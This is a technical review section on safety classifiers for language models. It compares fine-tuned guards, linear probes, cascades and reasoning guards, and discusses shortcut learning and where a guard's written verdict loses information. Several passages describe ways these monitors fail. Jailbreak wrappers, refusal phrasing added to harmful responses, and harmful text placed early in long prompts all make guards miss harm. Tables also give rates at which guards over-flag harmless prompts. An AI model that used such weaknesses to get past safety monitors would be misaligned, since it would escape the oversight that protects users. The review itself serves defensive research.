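Another way to find out how much fine-tuning has to change in a model is to limit what it can change. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet family of models to train several kinds of classifier on the same 70,000 or so synthetic prompts, half of which were requests for information about biological weapons. Some classifiers were linear probes on the largest model. Others were copies of that model in which they retrained only the last 1 to 16 layers to output "harmful" or "not". The rest were standalone classifiers of several sizes, which they trained in full.

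Retraining one layer worked almost as well as retraining the whole model. The resulting model performed about as well as a fully trained model that needs a quarter of the largest model's compute to run. Retraining more layers brought no clear improvement. The better linear probes performed better than a fully trained model that needs 2% of the largest model's compute, but worse than one that needs 9%.

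A single retrained layer at the top can add little new information about harm, so the frozen layers must already have computed most of what the classifier needed. The retrained layer is still much more powerful than a linear probe, since its attention can collect evidence from every position in the prompt. The prompt also ends with a question about whether it contains harmful biological information, which lets the frozen layers gather relevant evidence at the question's tokens.

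Full training did help on data like the training set. Fully trained classifiers had a much lower validation loss than partly trained ones that did equally well on the test set, which contained new kinds of attack and realistic harmless prompts. Cunningham and colleagues think the partly trained classifiers generalised better because they were built on a larger model. Fitting the synthetic data more closely evidently didn't help much with new attacks, though nobody had designed those attacks to defeat these classifiers.

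### Probes, prompted models and cascades

A capable language model may already have a good readout before anyone trains it as a guard. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues tested this on requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with Gemini models given only a written instruction to detect such requests. The table gives error rates in percent. The overall error weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

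| Classifier | Overall error | Long-prompt attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04 | 6.1 | 13.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 3.71 | 55.4 | 27.4 |
| Probe on short windows of text | 2.64 | 3.0 | 26.3 |
| Linear probe on the average of all tokens | 6.18 | 99.1 | 63.3 |

The prompted Flash model used no labelled examples, yet had a lower overall error than either probe. The simple linear probe missed nearly every attack hidden in a very long prompt, because it averaged over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The better probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It learned only from short prompts but missed 3% of the attacks in long ones. Most of the simple probe's failure on long prompts therefore came from how it combined tokens, and the harmful request was still decodable from the activations.

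In this comparison, the probes have the advantage of labels and the prompted models have the advantage of instructions, so it can't show what fine-tuning adds. It does show that a probe isn't always the better way to get a judgement from a model. A model's written verdicts may be weak because it is small or was trained on a different task.

Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe and the language model in a cascade. If $p(x)$ is the probe's score, the cascade passes the text when $p(x) \le \tau_1$, flags it when $p(x) \ge \tau_2$, and sends everything in between to the language model. Sending about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, although the confidence intervals overlap.

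Cunningham and colleagues found a similar effect with a low-compute filter that passed suspicious prompts to a fully trained classifier. With the best filters, the system used less than a tenth of the compute needed to run the full classifier on everything and performed about as well, sometimes slightly better. They think the small improvement occurs because the filter and the classifier make uncorrelated errors, so the filter screens out some texts that the stronger classifier would have wrongly flagged.

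Combining a probe with a guard's verdict can improve accuracy even if the guard doesn't underuse its representations. The probe may correct some of the verdict's mistakes because it uses information that the verdict doesn't, but two equally good classifiers with independent errors would also correct some of each other's mistakes. This gain would show underuse only if it were larger than the gain from adding a second verdict from another model of the same quality.

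### Feature distortion

Fine-tuning can also make a model less accurate than a linear probe on data unlike its training data. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning of image models with linear probes on the same models, kept frozen. On test images like the training images, fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy and the probes 83%. On ten datasets whose images differed from the training images, fine-tuning averaged 59% and the probes 66%.

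For example, suppose the right answer is $x_1 + x_2$, and the pretrained model already computes the feature $x_1 + x_2$. A new output weight $v$, which starts at zero, multiplies this feature. In every training example, $x_2$ is zero.

A linear probe changes only $v$. It reaches $v = 1$ and is right everywhere. Fine-tuning changes $v$ and the feature's weight on $x_1$ together, and stops once their product is 1. With very small training steps, this happens when $v$ is about 0.79 and the weight on $x_1$ is about 1.27. The weight on $x_2$ stays at 1 because no training example gives it a reason to move. The model now computes

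$$0.79\,(1.27\,x_1 + x_2) \approx x_1 + 0.79\,x_2,$$

which is right on the training data and wrong whenever $x_2$ isn't zero. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. The features change for inputs like the training data, the output layer adapts to the changed features, and the combination no longer fits other inputs.

Training the output layer first and then fine-tuning everything avoids most of the damage. In the example, $v$ is already 1 when fine-tuning starts, so nothing has to change. On the image datasets, this two-step method scored 10 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on shifted data and one point higher on familiar data. Even ordinary fine-tuning could beat probes on shifted data when the pretrained features were poor or the shift was small.

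Fine-tuning could distort a guard's features if the training data covered only some kinds of harm, but Kumar and colleagues' theory doesn't apply directly. They prove their result for simple linear networks whose output weights initially don't suit the task. A generative guard starts with a pretrained output layer. If the guard is built on a good chat model, that layer may already give sensible verdicts, in which case less of the model has to change.

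Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on guards in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*. They trained models with 400 million parameters on 29,095 labelled prompts from Aegis 2.0. The models either wrote a verdict or used a new classification layer, and training either updated all their weights or used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The comparison model was Ministral 3 8B, a chat model about twenty times larger, which they prompted but did not fine-tune. The first two columns give balanced accuracy, and the last gives the share of harmless but alarming prompts that each model flagged, all in percent.

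| Model | Aegis 2.0 | WildJailbreak | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400M, new classification layer, full fine-tuning | 80.8 | 56.5 | 53.3 |
| 400M, written verdict, full fine-tuning | 81.3 | 57.7 | 45.7 |
| 400M, written verdict, LoRA | 78.7 | 55.7 | 66.0 |
| 8B, prompted for a verdict | 76.8 | 77.7 | 2.6 |

The trained models did better than the larger model on familiar data but much worse on the adversarial prompts of WildJailbreak. That resembles feature distortion, but the larger model's size could explain the result just as well. The comparison between training methods gives distortion little support. The randomly initialised classification layer did only slightly worse on new data than the pretrained output layer, and LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning even though it trains far fewer weights. However, LoRA's learning rate was probably too high, and LoRA can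 distort features too. The experiment also didn't include a probe on a frozen model, which Kumar and colleagues' theory compares with fine-tuning.

Alderete and colleagues found that training some models to write a one-sentence reason after the verdict helped much more than the choice of training method. The reason comes too late to affect the verdict at test time, so any benefit must come from training. With LoRA, adding the reason raised accuracy by 4.0 points on Aegis 2.0 and by 13 on WildJailbreak, and reduced false alarms on the OR-Bench prompts from 66% to 29%. Adding a meaningless sentence of the same length instead brought no improvement on Aegis 2.0. Training on labels alone may therefore have left these small models with a poorer representation of harm than they could have learned from the same prompts.

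Later training can do more damage. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* describes a two-billion-parameter version of Granite Guardian whose refusal rate fell from 85% to 0% after fine-tuning on 2,000 harmless instructions. The distance between its average activations for harmful and harmless prompts fell to 0.00. This suggests that the model had almost stopped responding to the content of its input, which looks more like a broken training run than the partial changes in Kumar and colleagues' theory. The behavioural test also used only 20 harmful prompts.

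### Probes that survive further training

If fine-tuning mostly adds a readout, a probe trained on a backbone should still work after the backbone is trained further. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this on four base models. Each had two successors, an instruction-tuned chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples curated with a stronger model. Tsatsos trained a probe for unsafe prompts on each base model and applied it unchanged to the successors.

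The average direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027. On OR-Bench prompts, which the probes hadn't trained on, the change ranged from a drop of 0.015 to a gain of 0.053. Under simple assumptions, a probe should keep a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation between the classes after a rotation of $\theta$, or 82% to 86% for the reasoning models. The probes kept 88% to 98%, so part of the rotation was probably in directions that they ignore.

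Further training may also have added a little information, since new probes on the successors scored 0.003 to 0.052 higher than the original probes had on the base models. But neither kind of successor is a guard, and fine-tuning on verdicts could change the harm direction more. Old probes may also fail after further training, as they did in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* until the researchers corrected them.

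A probe that keeps its AUROC may still not be ready to use. On the base models, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous, and on the reasoning models they flagged 38% to 68%. Tsatsos recommends setting a new threshold for each dataset.

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) had six chat models respond to prompts and used a real guard, Llama Guard 3, to label the responses. They then trained linear probes to predict those labels from the chat models' own activations. With only 600 training prompts, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.965 on BeaverTails and 0.886 on ToxicChat. Models without guard training therefore contain most of the information needed to imitate Llama Guard's verdicts on these prompts. Some of this information may be about refusal, since a chat model's activations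 should show whether it is refusing, and Llama Guard will usually label a refusal safe.

Bakker and Louizos also moved probes between unrelated models by describing each text by its angles to a shared set of reference texts. When the researchers used the other models to choose which probe to transfer, the transferred probes scored 0.864 and 0.836. Transfer sometimes failed even when a new probe on the receiving model worked well, so a failed transfer is weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

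### Shortcuts in the training labels

A guard can fit its labels well by learning patterns that have little to do with harm. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) found that some ordinary words are much more common in one class of WildGuard's training prompts, harmful or safe, than in the other. They built meaningless prompts from words associated with the harmful class. WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard generally flagged more of these prompts when they contained more of those words. Words associated with the safe class had the opposite effect on harmful prompts, more strongly in NemoGuard.

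Removing a shortcut introduces some errors because shortcuts often lead to the right answer. Tasawong and colleagues estimated the effect of harm-associated words by scoring each prompt with its words shuffled, then subtracted that effect from WildGuard's original score. Subtracting the full effect raised average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered recall from 93.6% to 86.3%, leaving F1 almost unchanged.

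*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) traces another shortcut to how developers collect responses. Developers often get safe examples from models that refuse and harmful ones from models that comply. WildGuard's training data, for example, contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled harmless. A guard trained on such data can learn to treat refusal language as a sign that a response is safe, even when the rest of the response is harmful.

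Adding refusal language to harmful responses made WildGuard change many of its correct verdicts, while adding neutral sentences had almost no effect. Feng and colleagues also tested guards from the Aegis 2.0 family, whose training data includes a wider variety of safe responses, and found them much less sensitive. The effect also appeared in Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard and was generally stronger in smaller models. This pattern fits the explanation that the labels caused the shortcut, although the guards also differ in other ways.

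The same study gives some of the best causal evidence that a guard can underuse what it represents. Feng and colleagues identified a small set of attention heads and neurons associated with the shortcut and suppressed them without retraining the guards. Before suppression, refusal language changed the verdict to "harmless" for an average of 16.4% of harmful responses across seven guards. Afterwards, the average was 3.4%, and performance on ordinary responses stayed about the same. The guards must still have had enough information to recognise most of these responses as harmful, but the shortcut had overridden it.

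Probes learn shortcuts too. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing telltale words cut the AUROC of linear safety probes on several models from 1.0 to below 0.10, which is far worse than guessing. Probes also learn the definition of harm used in their training labels. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), probes trained on WildGuard's data caught most harmful prompts in other datasets but raised many false alarms, which the paper attributes mainly to different definitions of harm. A probe that learns from a guard's training labels is therefore likely to inherit some of the same faults, even if the backbone it reads has had no guard training.

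## What is lost and gained by putting the verdict into words

Shortcuts learned in training can impair a guard's judgement, but a guard could also lose information in verbalization, the step from an internal state to a label or explanation in words. A verdict has to pass through one position, one output layer and one of two or three labels. A probe of the internal state might still find evidence that the verdict loses. Writing out its reasoning can also help a guard, because it allows more computation before the answer.

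### Bringing the evidence to one position

A harmful sentence in the middle of a long prompt affects the verdict only if attention carries information about it to the position where the guard writes its label. If attention fails to do this, a probe should detect harm at the sentence's tokens but not at the verdict position, and moving the sentence closer to the end should correct the verdict.

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested part of this in three chat models, none of them guards. The probes read the vector at the prompt's last token and were trained on plain harmful and harmless requests. Doda then wrapped harmful requests in jailbreak templates, which use role play and similar framing to get past a model's safeguards. The table shows the percentage of prompts the probes flagged.

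| Model | Plain harmful | Wrapped harmful | Wrapped harmful, wider probe | Harmless XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.0 | 72.2 | 78.0 | 23.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 94.6 | 86.9 | 87.6 | 32.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 95.0 | 63.6 | 55.7 | 36.0 |

These probes reduce the vector to 64 numbers before classifying it. Widening that layer to 1,024 numbers helped a little in two models and hurt in the third, so size alone doesn't explain why the probes missed wrapped requests. But the wider probes were also trained only on plain requests. A probe trained on wrapped requests might still detect the harm in the same vector.

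Doda also ran the probes on earlier tokens. In the 279 missed prompts where Doda could locate the original request inside the wrapper, the probe flagged the request's own tokens every time. But the probes also flagged at least one token in every harmless XSTest prompt. In Llama, the highest token score in those harmless prompts averaged 0.998, while the score at the last token averaged 0.229. A high score in the middle of a prompt is therefore weak evidence that harm was visible early and then lost, because some of the high scores that disappear by the last token are false alarms that later context has corrected.

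Modelling the whole sequence worked better. Doda fitted one statistical model to how activations change over the course of harmful prompts and another to how they change over the course of harmless ones, then checked which fitted a new prompt better. This method flagged 97% to 98% of the wrapped requests and only 6% to 15% of the XSTest prompts. However, every wrapped request in the test was harmful, so the method may partly have recognised the wrappers. Testing it on harmless requests in the same templates would show how much it relied on them.

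Guards seem to be sensitive to where the harmful part of a prompt appears. *Safety Reconstructed* padded prompts with uninformative text and moved the harmful part around, and the F1 of several guards fell sharply when it came early in a long prompt. Without probes on the harmful part itself, we can't tell whether those guards never recognised it or recognised it and later lost the information. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues came closer to showing such a loss in models that judge images. The hazard signal was present in the image region but mostly didn't reach the last position.

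### Late layers and label words

A guard's last layers should preserve information about harm, because they prepare its next token, which is usually the verdict. In a chat model the next token starts a reply, so the last layers might drop information about harm that doesn't help produce it. If late layers were a serious bottleneck in a guard, a probe on its last layer would do much worse than one on a middle layer, but Sawtell and colleagues found a difference of only two points.

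Guards that output formatting before the label, such as Llama Guard 3's blank line or Qwen3Guard's "Safety:", may be an exception. At the end of the template, their last layers are predicting those formatting tokens, so a probe there may recover less information about the verdict than one at the position where the model predicts the label.

Even in a chat model, the output layer keeps much of the useful information. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, trained several classifiers on a frozen 3B Llama model, using WildGuard's training data. A classifier on the logits of all possible first tokens had an F1 of 83.8 on WildGuard's test set, while simple pooling over every token and layer scored 82.8. An attention-based classifier that learned how to weight tokens and layers reached 88.6, close to WildGuard's own 88.9, but it had up to 35 million trainable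 parameters. Using more of the model's internal representations therefore helps only if the classifier can learn how to weight them, and part of the gain may come from the classifier's greater capacity.

The label words may be another source of loss. "Safe" and "unsafe" had everyday meanings before any guard training, and those meanings may fit a physical danger better than a copyright violation. A developer could test this by training the same backbone separately with the usual labels, with arbitrary symbols and with the two labels swapped, then comparing the mistakes. Alderete and colleagues' experiment offers indirect evidence. Their small models did about as well on Aegis 2.0 with a new classification layer, which had no earlier meanings, as with a written verdict. Either the label words did little harm there, or the benefits of a pretrained output layer offset the harm.

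### A training loss shared with other tokens

Guards often learn to write more than a verdict. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GuardReasoner 8B, which explains its reasoning before it answers, writes an average of 285 tokens, 269 of them reasoning. If every token counts equally in the training loss, the verdicts make up only a small part of it. Training could then favor the wording of explanations over the accuracy of the labels.

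Some developers try to prevent this dilution. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) averages the loss separately over label, explanation and formatting tokens before combining the three. This protects the label's share of the loss but doesn't show that dilution was a problem. It would be evidence of dilution if a guard's verdicts improved when its developer removed the other tokens or gave the label more weight.

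Extra tokens can also teach a model something about harm, as the one-sentence reasons after the verdict apparently did in Alderete and colleagues' experiment.

### From a graded score to one word

The loss from choosing a single label is easier to confirm, because it appears whenever the verdict score ranks texts well but the label classifies them badly. In *Safety Reconstructed*, ShieldGemma 2B has an average precision of 90.9 on SafeRLHF but an F1 of only 26.2. Qwen3Guard 8B has the highest average precision of the 13 guards tested, at 94.1, but only the fourth-highest F1.

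Anyone who can read the logits can undo much of this loss. *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (Praharaj and Kasundra, 2025) extends the idea to harm categories by estimating a probability for each one from the token logits.

Asking a model to state its confidence in words works less well. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) had models give a number from 0 to 100 with each answer. When the threshold allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless examples, recall fell to zero on several datasets, while scores based on the label's token probability did better. Coarse numbers could explain this result, because if a model gives its highest number to more than 1% of harmless texts, no threshold can flag anything and stay within the limit.

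### Classification heads and written labels

Qwen3Guard's streaming version replaces the written verdict with classification heads on the last layer. Comparing it with the generative version should help show what is lost by writing the label. The table gives average F1 for the 8B versions on seven English benchmarks of each kind. The averages that use the better mode on each benchmark come from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, and the others are plain averages of the benchmark scores in that report.

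| Texts and mode | Generative | Streaming |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, better mode per benchmark | 90.0 | 88.3 |
| Prompts, strict mode | 86.2 | 86.7 |
| Prompts, loose mode | 86.3 | 85.5 |
| Responses, better mode per benchmark | 83.9 | 81.1 |
| Responses, strict mode | 83.6 | 80.9 |
| Responses, loose mode | 82.4 | 80.7 |

The generative version has the higher published average in both cases. For prompts, much of its lead comes from choosing the mode after seeing the scores, which helps the generative version more because its scores differ more between the two modes. With the mode fixed, the two versions score within a point of each other. Replacing the written label with a classification head evidently brought no large improvement.

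The results for responses are weaker evidence about the output format. The streaming version classifies each token without access to the rest of the response, and it flags the response once it has flagged two tokens in a row. Its training labels are also less direct. To find where a response becomes unsafe, the Qwen team had language models continue it from each token and used the generative version to classify the continuations. A token counted as unsafe only if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a larger Qwen model also classified the text so far as unsafe. The streaming version could therefore have learned the generative version's mistakes.

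Even for prompts, the comparison tests only part of verbalization. Like the output layer, the classification head reads the last layer at a single position, so it can't recover evidence that isn't present there.

### Two meanings of "generative"

In statistics, a generative classifier models how probable a text would be among harmful texts and among harmless ones. A discriminative classifier models only how probable each label is given the text. Generative guards are discriminative by this definition, because their training loss is computed only on the answer.

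In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained five kinds of classifier from scratch on nine datasets of ordinary text, such as film reviews and news. The one most like a guard predicts a label after reading the text, although it also learns to predict the text. With 12 layers, it generally did worse than a true generative classifier when there were few labelled examples and better when there were many.

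It was also more fragile than an encoder with a classification layer. Randomly replacing 22% of the words lowered its F1 by a tenth, while the same drop in the encoder took 32%. Kasa and colleagues suggest that the replaced words corrupt the context from which the model predicts its label. But the encoder also attends to the words on both sides of each word, so the difference can't be attributed to the written label alone. Guards also start from pretrained models, which may make them less fragile.

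*Safety Reconstructed* applies the generative approach to guards. Its LLaDA-Guard computes

$$s(x) = \log p(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x \mid \text{safe})$$

by hiding parts of the text and measuring how well the model can restore them under each label. Every word then contributes to the score, where an ordinary guard's training asks only for the right label.

LLaDA-Guard's average F1 is 84.9, against 84.8 for WildGuard and 82.8 for Qwen3Guard 8B. Its average precision, which measures how well it ranks texts, is 92.7, the same as WildGuard's and below Qwen3Guard's 94.1. Its advantage is clearer on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. It correctly passed 88% of them, compared with 77% for WildGuard and 80% for Qwen3Guard. Its verdicts on responses were also less often improperly affected by the prompt, changing in 6% of test cases, compared with about 30% for WildGuard.

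These guards also differ in backbone and training data, so the scoring method may not explain all of the improvement. The method also doesn't guarantee that a guard will avoid shortcuts. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) cites evidence that fully generative classifiers, too, can rely on features that predict the label only in the training data.

### Reasoning as extra computation

A guard that writes its label immediately has a fixed number of layers to work out the answer. If it reasons first, each new token passes through all the layers again and can use the results of earlier steps. The guard may then reach an answer that no probe could have found in its representations at the end of the prompt, which would explain why reasoning succeeded on the rule-dependent cases where probes mostly failed.

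Results on ordinary harm benchmarks give less reason to write out the reasoning steps. REALGUARD starts from GuardReasoner and replaces the written reasoning with latent reasoning, in which the guard feeds its final vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. It does this an average of about two to three times before writing its labels. Mean F1 over harmful requests, harmful responses and refusals rose from 81.7 to 82.9 for the 1B model, from 82.5 to 84.3 for the 3B model and from 84.0 to 84.9 for the 8B model. The 8B guard's verdicts took 57 milliseconds instead of 792.

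Liu and colleagues also continued training the GuardReasoner models in other ways, which allows a more controlled comparison. The table shows the models' F1 scores averaged over harmful requests and harmful responses, leaving out refusals.

| Further training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, then labels | 78.7 | 79.9 | 80.7 |
| Labels only | 79.0 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| Latent reasoning, then labels | 79.5 | 81.3 | 82.4 |

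Written reasoning did not improve harm judgments over labels alone, although it raised scores for detecting refusals by one to two points. Latent reasoning did better than labels alone by 0.5 to 1.7 points. These results come from single runs, and the 8B model's latent-reasoning average over three runs was slightly lower, at 82.2. All the models had learned to write out their reasoning before this experiment, which may have helped even the version trained on labels alone.

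LR-Guard, built by Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, doesn't even need repeated steps. It adds 32 learned tokens to the end of the prompt: eight for the case that the request is safe, eight for the case that it is unsafe and 16 for weighing the two. LR-Guard is trained to make the activations at these positions match those of ARBITER, a guard that writes the same three stages as text. The table gives F1 for prompts. The last row averages six tests in which the training and test datasets differed.

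| Test | ARBITER, reasoning in text | LR-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.2 | 88.0 |
| WildGuard's dataset | 89.1 | 88.9 |
| ToxicChat | 82.3 | 83.7 |
| Other datasets | 76.4 | 76.3 |

LR-Guard processes all 32 tokens in one pass, so the tokens give it more positions but no more layers. It still matches its teacher on average, and for single prompts it produces its full output, a verdict with the unsafe phrases, about 19 times faster. Most prompts in these benchmarks evidently don't require long written reasoning at test time, even if that reasoning was useful in training.

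LR-Guard's verdict depends on what it computes at the added positions. When Islam and colleagues replaced the activations there with those from a text with the opposite label, the guard generally became less confident in the right answer. Activations from another text with the same label made it more confident on average. However, those positions may carry an early version of the verdict instead of a comparison of two cases.

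*Reasoning's Razor* found that written reasoning raises overall accuracy but can lower recall under a strict limit on false alarms. The near-certain scores already seen in a reasoning guard for images and text may explain the lower recall.

### What an explanation reveals

An explanation may reflect little of the internal state behind a verdict. REALGUARD has a separate small model that can explain a verdict afterwards. Liu and colleagues gave this model the conversation, the 8B guard's latent states or both, and had a larger language model judge the explanations. The judge accepted 88% of those based on both, 84% of those based on the conversation alone and 59% of those based on the latent states alone. The latent states therefore add something, but most of what makes an explanation acceptable is available to any model that reads the conversation. A convincing explanation isn't good evidence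 of how the guard reached its verdict, and Liu and colleagues give an example that fluently justifies a wrong verdict.

### Decisions made before the reasoning begins

Written reasoning can also have little effect on a model's decision. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied four open models that write out their thinking before they answer or refuse a request. A linear probe on the last-layer vector at the first thinking token predicted whether the model would refuse, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95 within the harmful and harmless sets of prompts. A probe that saw only which token the model wrote first was far less accurate. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end.

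When Ri and colleagues kept the first fifth of a model's thinking and sampled several responses from there, the responses mostly agreed on whether to refuse. They also compared each model with its thinking turned on and off. The usual outcome was the same either way for 70% to 97% of prompts, and no model became both less willing to help with harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones. Many passages in the thinking seemed to shift from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards an answer, or the reverse, but 71% to 92% of these shifts had no significant effect on the outcome.

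The probe result is less surprising than it sounds, because some prompts are more likely to get a refusal than others. A classifier that read only the words of the prompt might also predict many outcomes. Predicting a decision also doesn't show that the model has already made it. The experiments that restart or remove the thinking are stronger evidence, because they test what difference the thinking makes.

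The probe predicted whether these models would refuse, not whether they should, and refusing is a different task from labelling texts. Ri and colleagues also cite work on other reasoning tasks in which early activations predict the final answer well for easy questions but much less well for hard ones. A guard might likewise reach its verdict on an obvious request before it writes anything, but still need written steps to apply an unfamiliar rule.

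### When the output is the bottleneck

When a guard writes its label immediately, the best-supported explanation for lost information is that a graded score is reduced to one word, and access to the logits is enough to recover that score. Information could also be lost before it reaches the position where the guard writes its verdict, which is most plausible when a long text contains a short harmful passage. Late layers, label words and a shared training loss could each make the verdict somewhat worse, but the available comparisons give little reason to expect a large gain from fixing them.

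Writing out the reasoning helps when the answer depends on intermediate results, such as which limit applies and whether an amount exceeds it. The company can test whether a reasoning guard needs this text by training two probes on the same correct labels, one using activations from the end of the prompt and the other using activations from the end of the reasoning. If only the second probe does well, the written steps produced information that a single pass hadn't. If the first probe already matches the guard's final verdict, the company could skip the reasoning for texts of that kind.
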